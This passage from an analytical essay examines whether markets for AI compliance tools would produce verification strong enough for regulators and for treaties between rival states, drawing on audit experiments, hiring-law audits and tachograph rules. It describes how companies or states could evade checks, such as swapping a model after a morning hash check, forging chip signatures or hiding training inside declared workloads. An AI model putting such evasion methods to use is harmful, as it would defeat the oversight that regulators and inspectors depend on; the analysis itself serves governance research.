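The small provider keeps its documents rather than paying for proof. Its $150,000 fine is already 3% of turnover, the AI Act's ceiling for a company of that size, so a regulator couldn't change the decision by raising the fine. A demanding customer might change it, because the provider would break even if the chance that proof would win it that $200,000 rose from 5% to about 28%.

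The frontier developer buys proof only because the tool helps protect its secrets. If the tool reduced the chance of a leak by 0.05 points instead of 0.1, the total gain would fall to $4.8 million and would no longer cover the cost. This matters for the fourth premise because *S* includes the benefit of stopping the auditor from copying the model, but not the benefit of stopping the developer from deceiving the auditor.

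Governments can give developers more reason to seek checks by licensed private verifiers. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, lists several incentives. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a developer that submitted to such checks had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing it could show otherwise. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and purchasing departments could refuse to buy from unverified ones. Freedman runs Fathom, the organisation that published the article and backs this model. The incentives are plausible, but each would reward developers for getting a verifier's approval, regardless of how the verifier reached it.

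If the law doesn't accept documents at all, a company compares the full cost of proof with the profit it would lose by leaving the market, and it will usually pay. Makers of encryption products put up with FIPS 140 testing for this reason. Where the law does accept documents, the third premise depends on *P* and *V* being large, and two American cases suggest that both can be close to zero.

### Fines that few employers expect to pay

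In July 2023, New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year, these employers must hire an independent auditor to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

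Five months later, 155 students checked 391 employers for the results. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, or might give the software's score slightly less weight than the law requires for coverage. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

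Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later spent hundreds of hours collecting audits and found more of them, 116 published up to November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, although not all such software falls under the law.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. If an audit cost an employer $20,000 (another invented figure), it would pay for itself once the chance of the maximum fine exceeded about 3.7% a year. Employers had little reason to think the chance was that high. The city relied on complaints, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the state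 comptroller's auditors made to the city's hotline never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits.

Complying could also increase an employer's legal risk. An audit showing that a tool favours white applicants would help anyone who wants to sue, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fine. For an employer with such a tool, *P* is negative because the evidence raises its expected penalties, and a more rigorous audit would make *P* more negative.

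Employers that don't comply may soon be more likely to get caught. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, which suggests that some haven't done so. If the department starts finding the problems that the comptroller found, more employers will buy audits, though the law still won't require them to buy good ones.

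A case from defence contracting shows how *V* can vanish. American defence contractors have had to score their own compliance with a set of cybersecurity controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025, the Justice Department announced that the company would pay $4.6 million to settle the matter.

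For more than two years, the Army and the Air Force accepted a number that the company had assigned itself. A competitor with cryptographic proof of excellent security would have gained no advantage during that time, since both companies would have met the requirement. The settlement shows that a false report can become expensive, but the expense came years later, and a company that expects to avoid detection will discount it heavily.

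### Two tools that pass the same inspection

Suppose a regulator requires AI companies to prove that they serve the model they tested, and it accepts certificates from either of two tools. The lenient tool costs $20,000 a year and compares the model's hash with the approved hash every morning. The strict tool costs $120,000 a year, checks throughout the day, and resists tampering by someone who opens the machine. Its seller also pays outside experts to attack the tool.

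An honest company buys the lenient tool, because it has nothing to hide and would get the same approval if it spent the other $100,000. A dishonest company also buys the lenient tool, because it can swap the model after the morning check. A careless company has reason to avoid the strict tool, because the tool might catch an engineer's accidental swap and create a record the regulator could use. Under the decision rule, the strict tool costs more, offers the same *V* and *I*, and may have a lower *P*.

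The seller of the strict tool now has to cut its price, and an obvious way to save money is to stop paying outsiders to attack the tool. Customers won't notice, since they were never buying that protection. The seller might do better spending the money on faster installation or a clearer certificate, which customers do value. A market like this could have many buyers and healthy competition, which would make the tools cheaper and easier to use but leave them weak.

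If the regulator rejected the lenient tool, all the companies would have to buy the strict one. With 100 companies, that would add $10 million a year to spending on verification, some of which could pay for independent attacks. The regulator therefore determines how strong the tools are by choosing which to accept, but it can only set a high standard if it can tell the two apart. That takes expertise and probably some attack testing of its own.

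A company would pay for strong proof voluntarily if a weak tool exposed it to losses of its own. Leaked weights are one such loss. The same could be true for a bank that rents a model and wants to know that the vendor hasn't changed it. The bank is a verifier, so it wants the tool to work. But if the vendor chooses the tool and the bank only receives the certificate, the bank would find it as hard as the regulator does to judge how much the certificate proves.

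### What happened when auditors stopped working for the polluter

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how badly a market for pollution audits worked and tested a way to fix it. Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the state regulator.

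Plants chose and paid their own auditors, although the system had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit team could inspect at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

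Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for some of the plants. Their sample consisted of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and they randomly chose about half for a new system that ran for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
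- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

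The researchers also checked the accuracy of ordinary reports by sending the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, the fine matter from a boiler's chimney, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

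Prices help explain how this happened. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. As in the example of the two tools, customers paid for a document that the regulator would accept, and competition pushed the price below the cost of a proper audit.

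Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at the plants where the central fund paid it, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones. The auditors already knew how to measure pollution, but they no longer lost business by reporting honestly. Some false reporting remained, since auditors under the new system placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, while back-checks found 14% there.

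Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the fall as 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest plants responded most because truthful evidence exposed them to the harshest penalties. The regulator often cut off power or threatened closure when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so for smaller violations.

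A later project in Surat supports the same conclusion. It involved 344 factories that were already installing meters to send the regulator live pollution readings. Half of them, chosen at random, also joined a market in which they had to trade permits to pollute. J-PAL reports that the factories in the market cut emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the rest. Both groups had meters, so the difference came from attaching a price to the readings.

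The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began. But paying auditors differently didn't solve the completeness problem, which appears in this industry as missing reports. In each year of the new system, about 30% of its plants filed no audit, much the same as before, and the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were among those that didn't file.

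Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they call the numbers "far from definitive". The regulator found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. The plant still pays for the audit, at a fixed price, but software now picks the auditor.

### Paying AI auditors differently

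Frontier AI audits are starting with the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which companies choose and pay their own auditors. The Illinois law forbids fees that depend on the findings, which removes the crudest form of pressure. But a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the next year, which gives auditors a reason to go easy on a client worth $1 million or more. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

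| Who pays and who chooses | What it would fix | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays and chooses | Nothing, but it is simple and protects secrets by contract | Auditors compete to be lenient |
| Developers pay a fixed fee and a regulator assigns auditors | An auditor can't lose the client over a bad report | Few firms are qualified, and some will have conflicts of interest |
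| An insurer pays and chooses | The payer loses money if the audit misses a danger | The insurer ignores harm that its policy doesn't cover |
| The government pays and chooses | The auditor depends on the public's representative | Budgets can be small, and politics can affect the choice |

The second arrangement is closest to Gujarat's, but it would need to be modified for frontier AI because an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, whereas a pollution auditor can learn a textile plant in a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors face high start-up costs, as they do with a large company's accounts. A regulator might assign an auditor to a developer for three years and bar the developer from ending the contract early.

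Back-checks would be easier to copy. With only six large developers, checking a random fifth would mean checking about one a year. A regulator could instead choose a fifth of the tests at each developer and have a second team repeat them. In a related proposal, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent studies of audit quality and publish the results. If auditors lost fees when a second team contradicted them, they would want tools that produced the right answer and would start to pay for stronger proof.

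Hadfield and Freedman put more weight on licensing. In their scheme, governments set the outcomes, competing verifiers design and run the tests, and a verifier whose methods fall short can lose its licence. The article doesn't specify who would choose the verifier for each developer. If developers chose, they would have a reason to prefer the most lenient licensed firm. The threat of losing the licence would have to outweigh this pressure to be lenient, and in Gujarat a similar threat did not. Regular back-checks would make the threat more credible, because the government would learn which verifiers were making errors.

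### A device the law made compulsory

The digital tachograph is a more encouraging precedent for toolmakers. Since May 2006, new lorries and coaches in the EU have had to carry this device, which records driving time so that inspectors can check whether drivers have rested. The recorder, its motion sensor and the driver's smart card all need security certification. Hauliers can't offer a signed declaration instead, so the law created a dependable market for tamper-resistant hardware, which manufacturers such as VDO and Stoneridge supply.

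Hauliers, however, don't buy the device to prevent their own tampering, and some tamper with it. A well-known method is to place a magnet on the gearbox sensor, so that the recorder logs a rest while the lorry is moving. The cryptography still works, but it protects a false record, just as a proof of accuracy would if a bank had listed defaulted loans as repaid.

The EU responded by requiring new recorders, from October 2012, to compare the sensor with a second source of motion data. Since June 2019, new vehicles have needed a "smart" version that also records satellite positions and lets inspectors check for warning signs by radio as a lorry passes. A later version, required in new vehicles since August 2023, records border crossings automatically. Police still find manipulated tachographs, but cheating now takes more effort than using a magnet.

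This is decent evidence for the third premise and partial evidence for the fourth. Companies that had to buy the devices kept paying for stronger ones because lawmakers studied the attacks and raised the standard. But the first fix took more than six years, which is longer than the time since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and AI developers replace their models several times a year. Police can also stop a lorry on the road and see that it is moving, while AI inspectors may have no equivalent check.

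### Proofs that fail in the open

Supporters of cryptographic proof can object that much of this evidence concerns human auditors. A plant in Gujarat could find someone willing to write down a false number, but that wouldn't work with a zero-knowledge proof. The verifying software accepts or rejects the proof by a fixed procedure, and anyone with the public values can run it again. If every verifier runs the same software, a developer gains nothing by looking for a lenient one. Checking a proof can also take less than a second, as in the small credit model described earlier, so a regulator could check every proof instead of a fifth of them.

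This would prevent the kind of fraud that Duflo and colleagues measured, in which auditors made up results, and let verifiers compete on price without sacrificing honesty. But these benefits depend on the tool being sound. A false proof that exploits a bug passes every check, and so does a false attestation signed with a stolen key. Infineon's weak keys looked normal for at least five years. Finding such flaws takes expensive attack testing that compliance customers have little reason to fund, so the fourth premise fails where it matters most for proofs.

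Even a perfect proof tool proves only the statement it is given, and in most compliance markets the company helps choose that statement. New York's bias audits under Local Law 144 show how much discretion this gives companies. The main figure in each audit is an impact ratio, which divides the rate at which the audited tool selects one group by the rate for the most selected group. A common rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum for these audits.

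Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio of their selection rates is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which just avoids the warning. Suppose the tool also rejected 25 applicants who didn't state their sex. The law leaves them out of the ratio, but the audit must disclose how many there were. If all 25 were women, the true selection rate for women would be 40 / 125 = 0.32 and the ratio would be 0.64. Even then, a zero-knowledge proof could establish beyond doubt that the ratio calculated under the law is 0.8.

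This complication is common. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the audits gave enough detail to calculate a range, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the missing people belonged to the group in question. If the missing people resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

Employers could also rely on data pooled from several companies, so an audit might contain few of their own applicants or none. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of real hiring records, and some auditors generated the scores at random. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it reported a tool failing. Employers didn't always choose flattering figures, though, since at least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of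 the audits.

Cryptographic proofs would not fix most of these problems. A company could commit to its random test scores, prove the ratio correctly and publish a certificate that any applicant could verify. To prevent this, the regulator or the auditor has to choose the measure and the data, and decide how to treat missing records. Brundage and colleagues ask for part of this when they write that auditors should define the metrics themselves instead of validating a company's preselected approach. However, a developer that controls its auditor's fee is well placed to resist this.

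## Whether compliance tools would hold up between rival states

The fifth premise is that a tool strong enough for a regulator would also serve a government that suspects a rival of cheating. If regulators rejected weak tools and companies paid for strong ones, treaty inspectors could use much of what the compliance industry had developed, including its software, file formats and trained staff. But they couldn't trust the chip maker as the industry does. They would also have to look for undeclared data centres, which compliance customers rarely pay for.

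### A company and a rival state as the cheater

| | A regulator checks a company | A state checks a rival |
|---|---|---|
| The cheater's resources | A company's budget, and staff who risk prosecution | Possibly billions of dollars and an intelligence service |
| The building and the chips | The company or its cloud provider holds them, but the law can give the regulator access | The rival holds them and controls the police and courts |
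| The suppliers | Usually independent of the company | May all follow the same government's orders |
| Hidden facilities | Irrelevant to most rules | The verifier has to rule them out |
| Trust in the tool | The regulator decides what to accept | Both sides must trust it, and each may fear spying |

How hard a compliance tool must be to defeat depends on what a cheater could gain and spend. Suppose a company would save $200,000 by secretly switching to a cheaper model. A tool that costs $1 million to defeat would deter it, but $1 million would hardly deter a government that expected a decisive military advantage. Scher and Thiergart assume that states may spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement. They want verification to make cheating far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. They also warn that states may be able to use methods that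 AI companies avoid to save money.

A government that keeps the chips in its own buildings has plenty of time to attack them and can destroy as many as it likes in the process. Researchers with physical access have defeated commercial secure hardware more than once. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia didn't intend the confidential computing on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A bank that runs its model at a large cloud company can usually accept this risk, because the cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own machines.

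Treaty inspectors have to rule out hidden facilities, so small gaps matter more to them than to a bank's auditor, for whom confirming 99% of credit decisions would be a very good result. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of treaty mechanisms, describes agreements that set a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors have to check all the computing power above it. In a country with a million AI chips, inspectors who accounted for 99% of them would still be missing 10,000. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months, so the missing 1% could be enough for a serious violation.

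Of the five differences, the need for mutual trust may be the least familiar to a commercial vendor. A regulator can order a company to install a device that the company dislikes. Between states, the country under inspection will worry that the device steals secrets or can switch off its chips, as Chinese regulators alleged about Nvidia's. The inspecting country will worry that the host has altered the device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, open-source design, scan the devices and take a random sample apart. American and Soviet technical teams set a precedent during the Cold War by working together on nuclear verification. But companies that sell secure chips normally keep their designs secret, and a treaty would require them to disclose far more than compliance customers ask for.

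### When the suppliers take orders from the cheater

Evidence about an AI system is usually more convincing when several companies confirm it. If a developer says it trained a model on 5,000 chips for two months, its cloud provider's bills and the signed reports from the chips should match that claim. Baker and colleagues consider a case in which such a match proves nothing because one government directs all the companies. The government could order the chip designer to add a hidden function, the manufacturer to keep quiet about it, the cloud provider to issue false bills and the developer to declare a harmless task.

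They wrote that most of the research problems this creates were getting "little to no work" in early 2025. Experiments have begun since then. Amodo is building a pilot that monitors the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of their computations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures a whole cluster's traffic for later checking. Neither is ready for inspectors to install across a country.

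Compliance customers seem unlikely to pay for chips that can withstand this kind of collusion. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Chip companies that reward outsiders for reporting flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical ones. A foreign government might pay much more to keep the same flaw secret. Manufacturers usually can't fix a flaw in the hardware itself after making the chip, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

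Inspectors can't simply examine the chips either. Harack and colleagues write that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Inspectors could take a sample apart, but they would still have some doubt about every chip they left intact.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for a treaty are also the least mature. They include counting a chip's computations, proving how a company trained a model and building enforcement into the hardware. Regulators and treaty negotiators could want different ways of counting. A regulator on a budget would probably start with the cheapest, which is to reuse the performance counters already on AI chips. Ansari considers this suitable for domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate, but judges it the weakest of three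 designs against cheating, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and a chip's owner can access them through its built-in software.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues address the collusion problem by using different kinds of evidence in six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. The last column of the table is a rough judgement based on the markets described in earlier sections.

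| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Demand from compliance customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the models, code and data they use | The verifier may not trust the chip's designer or manufacturer | Already on sale |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips | Little so far |
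| Analog sensors | Meters record power use or other physical signals, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Measurements are imprecise | Some power metering, for other purposes |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Loyal or frightened staff may stay silent | Laws can require them |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie convincingly | Auditors already do this |
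| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking reveal violations | Other countries can't easily check the findings | None |

The market is most active for chip security features, but Baker and colleagues see the most severe security problems with these features when they are used between rivals. Network taps and sensors would be separate from the AI chips, so two rival governments could choose suppliers they trust and add the devices to existing machines. The devices' designers could also put security before speed. However, the governments would have to infer a chip's work from measurements taken outside it. If power readings for a cluster of 100,000 chips were accurate to within 5%, the error could hide the work of 5,000 chips.

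Such errors may be worse when the operator is trying to cause them. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but that nobody had systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Researchers have started to create data for such tests. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current that an H200 draws, and cites a collection of readings that includes training hidden inside work declared as serving customers.

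Combining layers helps a great deal if they are independent. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, it would escape all three only one time in eight. But if all three covered only declared data centres, a hidden one would escape them every time. Baker and colleagues therefore give each layer its own way to search for undeclared chips, such as tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction. Employees could also expose an attack on the technical layers, since a government needs engineers to plant a hidden function and any of them might reveal it.

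### A data centre that neither side controls

Harack and colleagues' plan for protecting state secrets depends on a neutral data centre, where the verifier's tests would run on data that the prover had committed to earlier. Both governments would first inspect the prover's data centre, confirm which machines it contains and how they connect, and then monitor it for tampering. They would also build, guard and monitor the neutral site together, probably in a third country. The prover would deliver its encrypted data there, and only the agreed result of the tests would leave the building.

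The weakest point is the hardware that produces the commitments. Harack and colleagues suggest using either the confidential computing features of existing chips or separate devices in the network. Older manufacturing methods are good enough for making a network device, and both governments could supervise the process. If neither side trusts the other's device, the data could pass through one from each side and perhaps a third from another country. All the devices would have to produce the same commitments, and any mismatch would set off an alarm. Recording every exchange between individual chips would be impractical, so the devices would record what enters and leaves larger groups of chips.

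Neither government could bring anything into the neutral data centre or take anything out without the other's agreement. Each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory if someone attacked the site. Using several sites in different countries would prevent any one host from extracting concessions by threatening to close its site. States could also move some of their own AI chips to these sites, so that a state that broke the agreement would lose access to its chips.

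Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments couldn't yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They warn that data centres face security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and they don't believe any civilian AI data centre can currently resist a determined attack by a capable state. They call the question of whether anyone can build a neutral data centre "a major crux for the future of AI verification".

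The double-blind tests of Google's model were small-scale practice for the tests at the neutral site. The compliance market provides no such practice for the inspection of the prover's own data centre, in which a rival's inspectors walk through the building and trace its cables.

### Which parts would carry over

File formats for claims would be the easiest part to reuse, because nobody has to trust a format. Amodo lists three claims that an agreement might need to verify: that certain chips run models but don't train them, that the model in use has passed certain tests, and that training uses the agreed code and data. The second claim raises the same swapped-model problem described earlier, so a format written for a bank could express it with few changes. But none of the rules covered so far requires a company to prove that its chips did no training, so treaty negotiators would probably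 have to write that format themselves.

Open-source proof software might be the most valuable thing the compliance industry could pass on to rival states. The United States and China could each read the code for checking a zero-knowledge proof, compile it and run it on their own computers. Neither would have to trust the chip that produced the proof, though the proofs would still cover only declared work. Harack and colleagues called such proofs impractical at scale in 2025, but added that dramatic progress could make many of their conclusions obsolete. Progress has been fast since then, as Attestable's proof system shows. A bank that paid for faster proofs would therefore also improve a tool that rival states could use.

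Auditors' skills would transfer to treaty inspection more easily than the auditors themselves. Someone who has matched a developer's computing power to its training runs knows much of what a treaty inspector needs to know. But a rival government will worry about what an inspector remembers, because memories can't be erased. Harack and colleagues discuss rules for people who see sensitive material, ranging from a several-year ban on working for governments or leading AI companies to years of living in isolation. They consider isolation unworkable in most cases. Auditors who expect to move on to another client would dislike even the employment ban.

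Logs are more useful if companies start keeping them before states negotiate a treaty. Suppose companies start publishing commitments to their training records in 2027 for ordinary compliance, and states sign an agreement in 2030. Nobody could rewrite the earlier records to suit the agreement, although some might have been false from the start. Ansari rates the metadata and billing records that cloud providers already keep as the most immediately available kind of monitoring. But each provider's records cover only its own machines, so they leave out developers that own their chips.

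Experience from the pilots would be useful between rival states. The pilots have shown that agreeing on a test takes much longer than running it, and that a tester can end up relying on the company under test to check its own attestation. Negotiators could fix such problems before working with a government they distrust.

Rival states could not rely on a chip vendor's signing keys as customers do. A customer accepts a chip's signed report because Nvidia or another manufacturer vouches for the key, but China would have little reason to trust Nvidia's assurance, or the United States Huawei's. A government could order its national chip maker to sign false reports, and the signatures would still be mathematically valid.

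Physical protection would need a new design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If anyone tampered with the case, it would wipe its secret keys and could also destroy the chip. The design would be open source, and the case would have to resist attacks by states. The researchers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

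Ansari argues for a lower standard, in which inspectors can detect tampering with the hardware even if they can't prevent it. Much more commercial hardware could meet that standard, but it is of little use unless inspectors can examine the hardware in person.

Compliance tools also could not show that every advanced chip in a country had been accounted for. A treaty would need a record of all such chips in both countries, including those made before the treaty began, and that record has few obvious commercial buyers.

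### Cryptography that can be replaced

A compliance record may only have to last a few years, but an arms agreement can last for decades, and someone may break the cryptography in that time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, were unaffected. Even so, they now plan to convert their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

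The statement doesn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell from it which attestation tools are at risk. In general, a state with a method of forging signatures could produce false chip reports that looked genuine, and it would have good reason to keep the method secret. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

Switching to newer algorithms once may not be enough. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. No production systems were affected, but a treaty device built around HAWK would have had a serious weakness from the start.

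Operators of long-lived tools need to be able to replace the algorithms they use, including for old records. Suppose a developer used a hash function to commit to its training data in 2027, and that function later begins to look weak. Before anyone breaks it, the developer should use a new function to hash the data and the old commitment together, and publish the result. If the developer waits until the old function is broken, a verifier can no longer be sure that data matching the 2027 commitment is the original.

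Some proposed hardware would make it difficult to replace a signature method that failed. Ansari describes a design with thousands of small security blocks across each chip, which check licences with circuits built for one signature method and keep the keys in permanent memory. If that method failed, the owner might have to replace the chip. Software updates avoid this problem, but whoever controls them could use them to install a back door. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring updates at regular intervals, such as every three months, and would allow anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states to control them. Rival states would presumably insist on approving each update jointly, which could delay an urgent repair.

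### Inspections where the technology falls short

Governments may not have to wait for perfect devices. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for missing technology. They estimated in 2024 that secure location checks built into chips were at least two years away, but inspectors could already visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moved them. Tracking new chips would be easier than finding old ones, because fewer than 20 facilities made the most advanced chips.

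Random sampling makes inspections more practical. If a state had tampered with 5,000 of its million chips, inspectors who examined 600 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. This assumes that they recognise tampering when they see it and that the list of chips is complete. A state that tampered with only 50 chips would probably go undetected, but it couldn't train a frontier model on 50 chips.

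Physical access can also replace difficult analysis of software. According to Scher and Thiergart, one of the more promising ideas is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but a very slow connection to the outside. Inspectors would have to check the wiring but wouldn't need to see any code.

A rough calculation shows why this might work. A group that produces 100,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, sends out 0.4 megabytes a second. Groups training a 100-billion-parameter model together have to share updates to its weights, which total about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At 0.4 megabytes a second, one full set of updates would take almost six days to send, and a training run needs thousands. If engineers compressed the updates a hundredfold, however, each set would take less than an hour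 and a half. Scher and Thiergart count advances in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification.

Staff who work on a secret AI project could also provide evidence of it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in technical reports and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. A government that hid a project of that size would have to keep hundreds of people quiet. Inspectors could make reporting safer by regularly meeting staff in person, so that a meeting alone wouldn't mark anyone as an informer. But a government can choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

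How soon inspections could start depends on politics as much as technology. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Krawec rates the feasibility of compulsory hardware inventories for data centres as low, because no central body has the power to demand them. This is consistent with Scher and Thiergart, who assume strong political will and ask what governments could do with it.

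Krawec rates a public database of news, research papers, patents and chip shipments as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build one without permission. It would miss a great deal, but it could expose a false declaration. The nuclear agency similarly compares a country's reports with its inspectors' findings and other sources. An AI agreement could use compliance records as one such source of evidence. The records wouldn't have to withstand every attack by an intelligence service if a forged record also had to match inspectors' counts, power use and staff interviews.

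### A first step, a diversion or the same problem

Harack sees commercial tools as a first step and writes that confidential computing is "probably enough to get us started". Amodo likewise describes the field as moving in steps towards more robust and precise tools. Scher and Thiergart add that early work could be crucial even if countries need only domestic rules in the end.

The best argument for this view comes from Petrie and colleagues, who expect American export controls and demand for model security to pay for many of the parts a treaty would need. A developer that runs its model in a foreign data centre wants to stop the local operator from copying the weights. The operator has the chips in its own building and may have government backing, so the developer faces an attacker much like the one a treaty inspector would face. Unlike most compliance customers, the developer therefore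 has a reason to pay for strong physical protection. But the developer can choose a chip maker it trusts and doesn't need the operator to trust the device too.

Compliance work could instead divert effort from treaty verification. Few engineers work on it, and companies selling easier, profitable products could hire many of them. Regulators might also write today's attestation methods into standards, leaving chip makers little reason to change the underlying key systems and hardware. This concern is serious because chips are replaced slowly. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip counting of computations would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough. Meanwhile, new manufacturers may appear, which would make it harder for governments to add such a mechanism to every advanced chip.

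The diversion argument is much weaker for software, file formats and pilots, which people can revise in months. Separate network taps and sensors, which inspectors could add later, also reduce the risk of being stuck with weak chips. And without a market for compliance products, many of the engineers who would have built them would probably not do treaty work either.

Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 partly for agreements between states, but they think domestic regulators might eventually want it too. If a government believed a company's next model could help someone build a biological weapon, or could escape human control, it might no longer accept an audit in which a determined company could deceive the auditors. It would then have its own reasons to search for undeclared training runs and to pay for tools that resist expert attack. Much of the money for these tools could therefore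 come from domestic safety rules before any treaty existed.

This seems plausible if the risks grow, but such a government would still be checking companies on its own territory. It could send inspectors into their buildings, question their suppliers under oath, and choose a secret device made by a contractor it trusted. A rival state would have no reason to trust that device. If the government wanted its purchases to help with a later treaty, it would have to pay for designs the other side could inspect, even though its own regulators didn't need them.
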